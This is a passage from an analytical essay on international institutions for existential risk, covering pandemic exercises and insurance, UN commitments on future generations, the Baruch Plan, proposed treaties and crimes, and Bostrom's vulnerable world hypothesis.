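The 2018 and 2021 exercises used engineered germs, but most participants had no authority to commit a government. The WHO exercises involved the officials who would have to respond, but neither germ was engineered, as far as the WHO's public accounts show. The combination that Farquhar's team asked for therefore remains rare at best. There is also still no agreed international plan for an engineered pandemic that governments could test in an exercise.

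We should not expect too much from exercises alone. Clade X showed in 2018 how badly prepared the United States was for a new respiratory virus, yet the country still ran short of masks and tests two years later. Exercises can also feed suspicion. The organisers of the 2021 exercise set their fictional monkeypox attack in May 2022, the month a real outbreak began to spread around the world, and NTI had to explain publicly that this was a coincidence.

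### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

Farquhar's team endorsed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which the World Bank had announced in May 2016. It was meant to send money to poor countries much sooner than in the West African Ebola epidemic, when substantial funding arrived only in October 2014, after cases had risen tenfold since July. The facility would have up to $500 million of insurance and a smaller cash fund for outbreaks that the insurance did not cover. Donor countries would pay the premiums, and part of the insurance would come from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

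The team saw some value in this for engineered pandemics, if the conditions for a payout were broad enough. It also hoped that insurers might charge less to countries that improved their health systems. But it thought the sums were small compared with the $7 billion that Ebola response and recovery had cost. It thought direct help for poor countries' health systems was perhaps more important.

Later events supported these reservations more than the endorsement. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the insurance paid nothing because it required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The cash fund contributed about $60 million. For COVID-19, the insurance conditions included a 12-week wait and a test of how fast cases were growing. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when there were fewer than 10,000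 confirmed cases. The facility's conditions were not met until 17 April, when there were more than 2 million. The facility then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

The World Bank let the bonds expire in July 2020, abandoned plans for a second version and closed the facility the following year. A strict trigger makes insurance cheaper, but it delays payment until an outbreak is large, and money does the most good early. The Pandemic Fund, which the bank has hosted since 2022, instead gives grants before an outbreak for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff. It had awarded more than $1 billion by the end of 2025. Its approach is much closer to what Farquhar's team said mattered most, but the fund grew out of G20 talks after COVID-19, and there is no sign that the report influenced it.

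### Looking for the report's influence

There is little public evidence that the report caused any of these events. Its proposals on SRM repeated what earlier scientific reviews had recommended, and a separate campaign, the Carnegie Climate Geoengineering Governance Initiative, spent years pressing governments to take up the subject. Former prime ministers and other senior figures had already taken part in an international exercise in 2005, Atlantic Storm, in which they played world leaders facing a smallpox attack.

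NTI's 2021 exercise at Munich looks like a closer match. Participants in the 2016 workshop had ranked planning for engineered pandemics and side events at conferences such as Munich among their three best ideas, and NTI combined the two. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of the report's six authors, later joined Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the exercise. This suggests that the ideas may have spread more through people than through the report, but it does not show that NTI would have acted differently without either.

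The team had little chance to campaign for its proposals. The report was launched at the Finnish embassy in London, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*, but the Global Priorities Project became inactive soon afterwards, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Daws advised would-be reformers to name who will carry out each proposal and who will pay for it. The 2017 report mostly did neither, so no government had to explain why it had not acted.

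## What has the United Nations been asked to do, and what has it done?

Long before the 2017 report, campaigners and officials were asking the United Nations to speak for people not yet born. States have repeatedly agreed that future generations matter but have been much slower to create a post, a budget or an emergency power to protect them.

### Declarations on future generations

The UN Charter of 1945 begins with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war. In 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. Its third article concerns the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", which comes close to asking governments to prevent extinction. The declaration is not binding, and it assigned no official to check whether governments followed it.

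Later proposals would have given someone the job of representing future generations at the UN. According to United Nations University, the UN's research arm, the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on sustainable development contained a similar idea. Early drafts for the UN's 2012 Rio conference mentioned an ombudsperson or High Commissioner for Future Generations, but governments dropped this and asked the Secretary-General for a report instead. His 2013 report kept the High Commissioner as one option. The commissioner would have argued for future people inside the UN and advised governments, but could not have overruled them. A special envoy was a cheaper option.

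António Guterres, who became Secretary-General in 2017, revived the idea of an envoy in *Our Common Agenda* (2021). *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a forum post, notes that he wanted the pandemic to make institutions ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". His proposals led to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 together with a Declaration on Future Generations. States accepted the declaration and weakened or ignored most of the rest:

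| What Guterres proposed | What states agreed in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Declaration on Future Generations | A declaration that is not legally binding | A review due in 2028 |
| A special envoy for future generations | A sentence taking note of the proposal | On hold, with no budget |
| An Emergency Platform for global crises | A request to "consider approaches" | A task team and a short paper |
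| A new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised colonial territories, as a forum for future generations | No change to the council | Inactive, as it has been since 1994 |

To "take note" of a proposal, in diplomatic language, is neither to approve nor to reject it.

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) warns in its opening of "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The 2017 report had expressed hope for a text like this that governments could cite in later negotiations. But the Pact doesn't define existential risk, so a government can cite the phrase in support of almost anything. The United Nations' *About the Pact* counts 363 commitments in the Pact and its annexes, 261 of them for member states. Many concern long-standing UN business such as development finance.

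Supporters have exaggerated both how much states agreed and how new the declaration was. States adopted the Pact without a vote. The UN's account of the summit, *Warning Inaction Could Create ‘Dark Future’, Delegates Urge Remaking Global Governance*, calls this unanimous adoption, which is not quite the same. Russia had just proposed an amendment to keep the UN out of states' domestic affairs, and complained that governments had never properly negotiated the text. The Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

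*Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), a progress report by a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, calls the declaration the first intergovernmental agreement to formally enshrine the interests of the unborn, but UNESCO's members had adopted such an agreement 27 years earlier. The binding climate convention of 1992 also calls on its parties to protect the climate for future generations.

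### The Emergency Platform

The proposal for an Emergency Platform came out of the muddled response to COVID-19, when governments mostly acted on their own. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes it as a tool the Secretary-General would direct to release existing resources and divide the work among governments, UN agencies and others. A 2023 UN policy brief said the platform would be "a set of protocols" and not a standing body. The Secretary-General would activate it for a limited time after consulting states and the presidents of the General Assembly and Security Council. It could have covered pandemics, biological attacks, environmental disasters, digital network failures and unforeseen dangers.

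Some governments feared that the platform would let the Secretary-General interfere in their affairs or compete with the Security Council. During the negotiations, "the Emergency Platform" became the vaguer "emergency platforms", and the final text dropped the term. In the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, states asked for approaches that stay "within existing authorities", involve consulting governments and do not duplicate the work of existing bodies. The Pact also specifies that an armed conflict is not by itself a "complex global shock". A nuclear war would presumably qualify because of its effects on food and climate, but governments could waste time arguing about whether it does.

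The UN reports that it has set up an internal task team and prepared a short paper that maps existing mechanisms and defines the main terms. Neither step gives the Secretary-General any authority he lacked in 2021. The UN also planned to consult states in the last quarter of 2025.

The Secretary-General can already call meetings, and the Charter lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council. The platform would mainly have saved time by settling in advance who does what, which could matter a good deal in the first days of a fast outbreak. It would not have removed the rivalry that slowed the response to COVID-19. The Security Council took until July 2020 to pass its first resolution on the pandemic because the United States and China disagreed over mentioning the WHO.

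### An envoy without a budget

Governments fought over the Declaration on Future Generations for months. Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) says they contested every sentence, and many observers assumed there would be no envoy. On 7 October 2024, the UN announced at a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would appoint one. According to Tilbury, the official who made the announcement expected the appointment "in the coming weeks". In March 2025, Guterres said he would make the appointment later that year, according to Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025).

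That June, member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the UN left it out of its proposed budget for 2026. *Paragraph 32(a)*, part of the UN's online record of progress on the Pact, says the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms. Tilbury found that this was still the case in August 2026. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so the decision will probably fall to his successor.

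The UN is short of money. Toda Peace Institute's *From Reform to Reinvention* reports that the United States, the largest contributor, owes billions of dollars in unpaid dues, and that Guterres had warned cash might run out by mid-2026. The regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, roughly 7% less than the year before. The UN must also credit unspent money to its members, even when it went unspent because members had not paid. In January Guterres told governments to pay their dues or change the financial rules, according to the United Nations' *Tackle Injustice, Impunity Head On, Secretary-General Urges Delegates*.

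A single envoy with a small staff would cost a tiny fraction of that budget, so lack of money is only part of the explanation. States could have funded the post if enough of them had wanted it. But creating a senior job while cutting thousands of others is awkward, and nobody loses an existing service if the post is never created. United Nations University's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80* argues that an envoy would be especially useful during UN80, the current reform programme, by pushing it beyond short-term fixes. This is a fair point, since organisations under financial pressure tend to cut long-term work first, but it evidently did not persuade the states that control the budget.

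Less visible work has continued. The UN set itself a deadline of 30 June 2026 to create a network of officials responsible for future generations across its agencies, and its *Paragraph 31* lists this as in progress. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of supportive governments. Tilbury thinks these arrangements may prove as important as an envoy. They could also become an extra duty for officials who already have full-time jobs.

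### Future generations or young people?

Tilbury contrasts the UN with the European Commission, which adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness in March 2026. The strategy has a named commissioner and a progress report due in early 2028, some months before the UN's review. It commits the Commission to screening major proposals for their effects on young people and to finishing an index of fairness between generations. It also covers education, housing, mental health and inheritance tax.

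These are reasonable subjects for government, but most of them concern people who are alive now. The UN has drifted the same way, with Guterres presenting the envoy in March 2025 as part of his work for young people. Young people can protest, and most can vote or soon will, but people who would be born in 2200 can do neither. Extinction would mean they never live at all. A government could improve prospects for today's teenagers in every way the European strategy lists without doing anything about engineered pandemics.

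### Do national bodies for the future change decisions?

Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written to advise donors, predicts that commissioners or parliamentary committees will make politicians plan further ahead. It attributes short-term thinking to what officials know, what they want, and the institutions they work in. A commissioner can supply information and publicly embarrass a minister. That addresses the first cause and perhaps the second, but not the third, because the minister still has to win the next election.

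Founders Pledge counts the creation of future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom as successes, without measuring what they achieved. In the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, campaigners cite the growing number of national representatives as proof that a UN envoy would work, but it shows only that governments are willing to appoint such representatives.

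Wales has the best-known example. Under a 2015 Act, public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their decisions. They can reject the commissioner's recommendations but must publicly explain why. The usual evidence of the commissioner's influence is the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway relief road near Newport, which the first commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had recommended. The First Minister said the cost, well over £1 billion, was reason enough to cancel the road, and added that he would have given the environmental harm more weight than the inspector did. The commissioner may have influenced his view of the environmental harm, but he would have cancelled the road because of its cost alone.

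The Act has been weaker in court. When parents challenged the closure of a school, a judge described its central duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found good examples of long-term planning but concluded that the Act was not producing the system-wide change intended.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Once each term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term issues, and the committee responds. The committee also studies new technologies, but it seldom handles bills and does not control money. When COVID-19 arrived, Finland was better stocked than many countries because an agency with roots in planning for war and blockade had kept reserves of medical supplies, food and fuel. Defence planning may therefore protect future generations more than a committee created for that purpose, though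 the committee might still improve debate in ways that are hard to measure.

Two bodies with stronger powers did not last. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it demand information and ask for time to examine bills. Legislators let it lapse after one five-year term, partly because they resented the interference. In 2008, Hungary appointed a commissioner who could investigate complaints and challenge environmental damage, but it abolished the separate office at the end of 2011, leaving a deputy ombudsman. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that governments will want to close a body strong enough to obstruct them. A UN envoy would have far less power than either, which might help the post survive.

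None of these cases shows a commissioner or committee reducing the risk of a global catastrophe. Welsh ministers have no say over nuclear weapons, and most of the commissioner's work concerns transport, housing and public health. The School of International Futures also points to a Dutch "Generation Test" that officials apply to new policies. Comparing Dutch policies before and after such a test would give better evidence than counting how many countries have adopted one.

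### How often UN documents mention existential risk

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks and found 97 mentions. Of these, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war, and the other 30 concerned other dangers or existential risk in general. They concluded that the UN was paying too little attention, and urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, modelled on existing efforts against nuclear war and asteroids.

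The count is a better measure of what the UN says than of what it does. The UN's asteroid networks are one of the two models that Boyd and Wilson recommend, although asteroids account for at most a small share of the mentions. The WHO can improve disease surveillance without calling a pandemic existential. Nuclear weapons have also been on the agenda longer than the other dangers, starting with the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, which dealt with atomic energy. The imbalance is still too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the gaps that Rhodes and Kemp found by studying institutions instead of words.

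Repeating the search today would probably find many more mentions, but the count might mislead. Guterres named "three existential threats" in September 2026. *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026) lists them as runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Inequality does great harm and can make other disasters worse, but it does not directly threaten humanity with extinction or permanent collapse. Nuclear weapons, which dominated the earlier count, were not among the three.

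### Hazards that could escalate

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) mostly helps governments prepare for ordinary disasters such as floods and earthquakes. In 2020 it worked with the International Science Council, an association of scientific academies and unions, on a common list of 302 hazards. The two organisations then asked which hazards could lead to a global or existential catastrophe. Their 2023 briefing note, by Maxime Stauffer and colleagues, called for a better understanding of extreme scenarios, so that governments could prepare for them and model how one failure leads to another.

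Sundaram and Mani wrote their review to help prepare this note, but it was published two years after the note. The review recommends studying not only the hazard but also what would turn it into a global disaster. In a framework by Shahar Avin and colleagues, a catastrophe requires an essential system that fails, a way for the harm to spread worldwide, and a failure of prevention or mitigation. For an asteroid strike, these could be the food supply, a dust cloud, and the lack of any way to deflect the asteroid.

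The framework suits a disaster agency because it identifies useful work even when nobody can remove the hazard. UNDRR cannot stop an eruption or disarm a nuclear power, but it can help governments plan for the loss of a harvest. The framework also reveals a weakness in rules organised by hazard. Many disasters could damage the food supply, yet bodies that deal with nuclear weapons or volcanoes have little reason to plan how to feed the world afterwards.

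The briefing note and the review are advisory and do not bind governments. UNDRR's main agreement with states, the Sendai Framework, runs until 2030, so talks on its successor would be a natural place to include extreme scenarios. Most of the agency's money comes from voluntary contributions, which exposes it to aid cuts by individual donors as well as to the UN's general cash shortage.

Guterres also wanted the UN to publish a report on global risks every five years. It has produced the first, using data collected in 2024 from governments, companies, academics and others on what they think about risks and how ready they believe the world is. Officials can use it to see where opinion differs between regions. But the report doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, and people who have never experienced a danger may rank it too low, for the reasons Wiener gives.

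### A panel on the effects of nuclear war

In December 2024 the General Assembly accepted a proposal from Ireland and New Zealand to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The last UN study of this kind dated from the late 1980s. Guterres appointed 21 scientists in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. They are to examine the physical and social effects over days, weeks and decades, at local, regional and planetary scales, including those on climate, health, farming and the world economy.

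In committee, 144 states voted for the proposal, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. The United Kingdom argued that the world already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be. That is broadly true, but modellers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be, and governments far from any target need to know this to decide how many bad harvests to plan for.

The panel's findings could strengthen the argument for disarmament, which is probably one reason some nuclear states disliked the idea of the panel. They could also give neutral states a reason to store food. The panel cannot settle whether nuclear weapons prevent wars. Better estimates of the damage will not by themselves persuade a government that relies on deterrence, since it may argue that war becomes less likely as the expected damage grows.

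### One office or separate bodies

A single UN office for existential risks could look for dangers that no existing body covers and measures that would help against several dangers. Founders Pledge lists six things institutions need to do about catastrophes: foresee, understand, prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from them. Prevention requires the most specialised knowledge. Nuclear inspectors lack the expertise to inspect virus laboratories, and putting both jobs under one director would not change this. Foresight and recovery have much more in common across dangers. For example, a food reserve aids recovery from both volcanic eruptions and wars.

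Sundaram and Mani describe an existing framework for responding to biological attacks. It is voluntary and informal, and involves more than a dozen organisations, including the WHO, Interpol and agencies for food, animal health and disarmament. A central office might speed up initial communication, but it would still depend on these organisations for people who know how to treat patients or trace a pathogen.

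Specialised bodies can work without a central office once somebody has created them. The two asteroid networks grew out of recommendations by the UN's outer space committee in 2013, and they responded promptly to the asteroid 2024 YR4. A Global Challenges Foundation report, as summarised by the World Academy of Art and Science, contrasts this with the lack of a comparable mechanism for tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems, which it describes as a higher risk. The UN has since set up separate bodies for AI. On its own, this approach misses dangers that don't attract a group of determined scientists or governments, such as very large volcanic eruptions.

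The strongest case is therefore for a small central unit that finds gaps, runs exercises and publishes its advice, while specialised bodies continue to carry out inspections and research. The 2017 report warned that other departments might ignore a weak office or leave concern for the future to it, and the unit would face the same risk. It would help a little to place the unit close to the Secretary-General and to require agencies to answer its recommendations in public, as Welsh public bodies must answer their commissioner. The unit's cost would be modest, but the fate of the envoy suggests that states might still refuse to pay for it.

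No office could bypass the Security Council's veto. In 2022 Russia became the first state to use the Biological Weapons Convention's procedure for complaints to the Council, accusing the United States and Ukraine of breaking the convention. The Council rejected its request for an investigation, largely because the evidence was weak. Even with good evidence, the United States could have vetoed the investigation. When the permanent members agree, the Council can go much further than any of the declarations described here. In 2004 it ordered every state to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including states that had signed no treaty on the subject.

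## Could a binding treaty or a stronger world authority work?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if other states accepted an international authority with far greater powers than any UN agency has today. The Soviet Union refused. Supporters of a binding treaty on existential risk have to explain why a new attempt would do better.

### The Baruch Plan

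The plan began as a report by government advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who doubted that inspections alone could stop a state from making bombs. They proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Inspectors would not have to guess what a national plant was for, because any such plant run by a state would break the rules. States could still run less dangerous reactors under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory.

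The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. He warned that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

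Five days later the Soviet delegate replied with a three-page treaty text. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) put the ban first and left control until later. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, states would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six.

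| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First steps | Set up the authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones |
| Dangerous plants | Under the authority's management | Left with states |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under national laws, with the veto kept for any Council action |

Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, both secret. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

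### Why the plan failed

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that Baruch insisted that no country be able to veto punishment. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic". But Zaidi and Dafoe argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the veto probably had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote.

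The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the talks as a debate in name only, in which neither side seemed willing to compromise. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. American officials relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years.

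Soviet documents published later complicate this account a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a November 1946 cable in which Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved the proposal two days later. But Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and offering a reasonable alternative was a sensible way to embarrass the Americans in the meantime. Gromyko said four decades later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

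Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to cause it. One was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors with enough access to find a hidden bomb programme would also have learned a great deal about the country's other defences. Soviet leaders saw extensive foreign access as a fundamental risk, and better drafting would not have removed that fear. The evidence about Soviet thinking is more limited than the evidence about American thinking, but it fits this explanation better than the one that blames Baruch's wording.

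The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### Treaties on catastrophic risk in general

A framework convention would require the least of states. They would first agree on general aims, regular meetings and a secretariat, then add binding protocols later, as they did for the ozone layer. In 2013 the American lawyer Grant Wilson outlined a treaty on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, with an expert body, laboratory safeguards and some oversight of scientific publications. He listed provisions for negotiators to develop rather than writing a finished text. *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed a much broader scheme. It redrafted the UN Charter article by article to provide for complete national disarmament and a world police force. Neither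 proposal came close to adoption.

The ozone negotiators knew that their first protocol had to cut a few named chemicals. A convention on existential risk would have no such obvious next step, and a protocol on laboratories would be about as hard to negotiate as a separate treaty. The convention would be more useful for dangers that no treaty covers yet, because states would already have a procedure for assessing them and adding rules.

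Rhodes and Kemp suggest "tail-risk treaties" on extreme climate change. These would require a harder promise, because states would commit in advance to drastic measures if warning signs appeared. Governments might agree because they think they will probably never have to act, but for the same reason they might not be ready if they did. The trigger would also have to come early. The Global Priorities Project puts the delay between emissions and the resulting warming at 25 to 50 years, although other research suggests that most of the warming arrives within about ten. The Project also expects about 40% of the peak concentration of carbon dioxide to remain in the air a thousand years later. A treaty triggered by severe damage would therefore come too late to prevent much of it, so the trigger would have to be something like the behaviour of an ice sheet.

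Posner went further in *Catastrophe* (2004) and proposed an international environmental protection agency that could enforce the rules. States would have to let officials outside their control impose costs on their industries. Few have done so outside the European Union, whose members also share a court, a budget and a large common market.

### A crime of endangering humanity

Criminal law could apply to the individuals who take the risks, such as a minister or the head of a laboratory. In 2017, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime of "postericide", which she defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. The Global Priorities Project discussed making "existential risk negligence" a crime against humanity. This would go further, because negligence can include failing to notice an unjustified risk, whereas recklessness requires knowing about the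 risk and taking it anyway.

Neither version fits the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. Two-thirds of the court's members would therefore have to adopt an amendment adding the new crime. The court still could not prosecute that crime when it was committed by nationals, or on the territory, of members that had not accepted the amendment. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France are members.

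The crime would have to cover endangering people, since no court would be left to try a case after human extinction. Judges would then have to decide which risks were unjustified. A president who keeps nuclear weapons on high alert could argue that this makes war less likely, and there is no agreed estimate of the risk to settle the question. A narrower crime, such as creating a pandemic germ in order to release it, would be much easier to define and prove. But it would not cover most of the conduct that worries researchers, because the people involved do not intend a catastrophe.

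In 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed that the International Criminal Court recognize a crime of ecocide, or mass destruction of the environment. The proposal's progress should give some idea of how willing the court's members are to extend its jurisdiction to reckless harm.

### What the law already requires

States already have a legal duty to prevent serious harm to their neighbours. In an early case, fumes from a smelter in Canada damaged farms in the United States, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible. The UN's International Law Commission set out the modern duty in articles in 2001, which cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. Under these articles, a government should assess any activity that carries such a risk, require permission for it, and notify and consult the countries that might suffer.

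The duty requires due diligence, so a state must take reasonable care but need not guarantee the result. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the standard of care was stringent and that states must also regulate private companies. The court held that states owe these obligations to the whole international community, so even countries that have suffered no special damage can complain. Lawyers could make a similar argument about a laboratory that risked starting a pandemic.

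Getting such an argument before a judge is much harder. The court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The president's casting vote decided the British case.

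The law is also unclear about the use of nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using them would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether a state could do so in self-defence when its survival was at stake, which is when a nuclear power would be most likely to use them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nuclear bombs happen to be much harder to build than that, but another discovery might make mass destruction that easy. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies become much better at preventing it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that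 lasts over a decade.

He traces the danger to three features of the present world. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, states cannot reliably solve their most serious collective problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He doubts that anyone can change people's motives enough, which leaves the first two features to change.

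Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" meant to stop individuals. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would watch the recordings it flagged. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost about $1.2 trillion a year worldwide, or roughly 1% of world output.

Accuracy would be a greater obstacle than money. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. A system that caught 99.9% of them would still miss eight. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else in a year, it would produce eight million false alarms. Officers could clear most of these with a phone call, but a frightened government might take harsher measures. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might strongly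 support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Surveillance would do little to stop states that saw an advantage in striking first, and it might help them fight wars. To prevent such attacks, he proposes global governance strong enough to ban the weapons and inspect every country. The governing body might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state cheated. Either a world government or a single dominant superpower could impose the rules.

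Bostrom argues against waiting until a danger becomes clear, because treaties can take decades and there might be only days of warning. Governments could build the surveillance system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a tool of oppression ready for any future ruler. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the data would reduce the risk, but a ruler who controlled all of them could still abuse the system.

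Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He offers a reason in their favour, but its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which nobody knows.

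Some of his smaller proposals are useful even if the hypothesis is false. They include background checks on staff in certain laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers, so that customers could not buy their own machines. These measures also need international cooperation, because a customer turned away in one country can order from another.

### Getting states to join and comply

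States cannot vote a strong world authority into existence over the objections of the great powers. All five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so each would have to agree to lose its own veto. A separate treaty could avoid the Charter, but it would bind only the states that joined.

Verification depends heavily on the technology. The Baruch Plan could focus on controlling uranium, which bomb-makers need in large quantities and must process in conspicuous plants. Engineering a germ requires no such material or plants. Legal powers can also go unused. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but none ever has.

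In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club as a way to enforce cooperation. Its members would charge an agreed minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from all non-members. The tariff would make free riding expensive, which ordinary climate agreements do not do.

In the earlier example of ten equal countries, each country pays 250 billion dollars towards prevention if it joins, and keeps a tenth of the benefit from everyone's spending. Suppose each member can also inflict a loss of 40 billion on every outsider at no cost to itself. If five other countries have joined, staying out costs a country 200 billion in penalties and about 34 billion in lost protection, which is less than the 250 billion it would pay to join. If six have joined, staying out costs about 271 billion, so the country does better to join. A club like this would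 tend to collapse if it started too small and attract everyone once it was large enough.

In Nordhaus's model, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to get most countries to join when the carbon price was $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was not enough. Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. This is weaker than Nordhaus's proposal because it charges for a product's emissions and does not penalise a country simply for staying outside.

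Clubs are better suited to climate change than to weapons. A government may give up a little profit to keep its export markets, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through years of far harsher sanctions. Members would also find it expensive to punish an economy as large as China or the United States. Even so, members can impose a tariff without starting a war, which is a clear advantage over the penalties in Baruch's plan.

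A treaty also needs rules for leaving. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, after the prosecutor began examining killings in the government's campaign against drugs. The court kept its power over crimes committed while the country was a member, and in 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague. A similar rule in a weapons treaty could expose officials to punishment for violations committed before their country left, but it would not prevent a state from leaving and then building the weapon.

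### The danger of a world tyranny

A world authority could itself become an existential catastrophe. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warned that fear of other disasters might lead people to create a world government that later turned totalitarian. Such a regime would have no rivals, and its subjects would have no freer country to envy or flee to. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

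These are guesses, but the increase from 0.1% to 25% would be a large risk to accept for safety even if Caplan were wrong by a factor of several. Whether it would be worth accepting depends on the danger from everything else. If existential risk stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving the next ten centuries. If a world government halved that risk but brought a 25% chance of permanent tyranny, the chance of avoiding both existential catastrophe and tyranny would be about 31%. If the original risk were only 1 in 60 per century, the same government would reduce humanity's chances from about 85% to 69%. Both calculations assume that the government would halve the risk, which Caplan's critics would have to show.

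One reply is to limit what any authority can do. An agency that inspects virus laboratories needs no power over newspapers, elections or schools. Bostrom says his argument supports only the capacity to prevent extremely harmful acts, not a general power to make states cooperate. Written limits may not hold, however, because an authority strong enough to disarm a nuclear power could also ignore its own charter.

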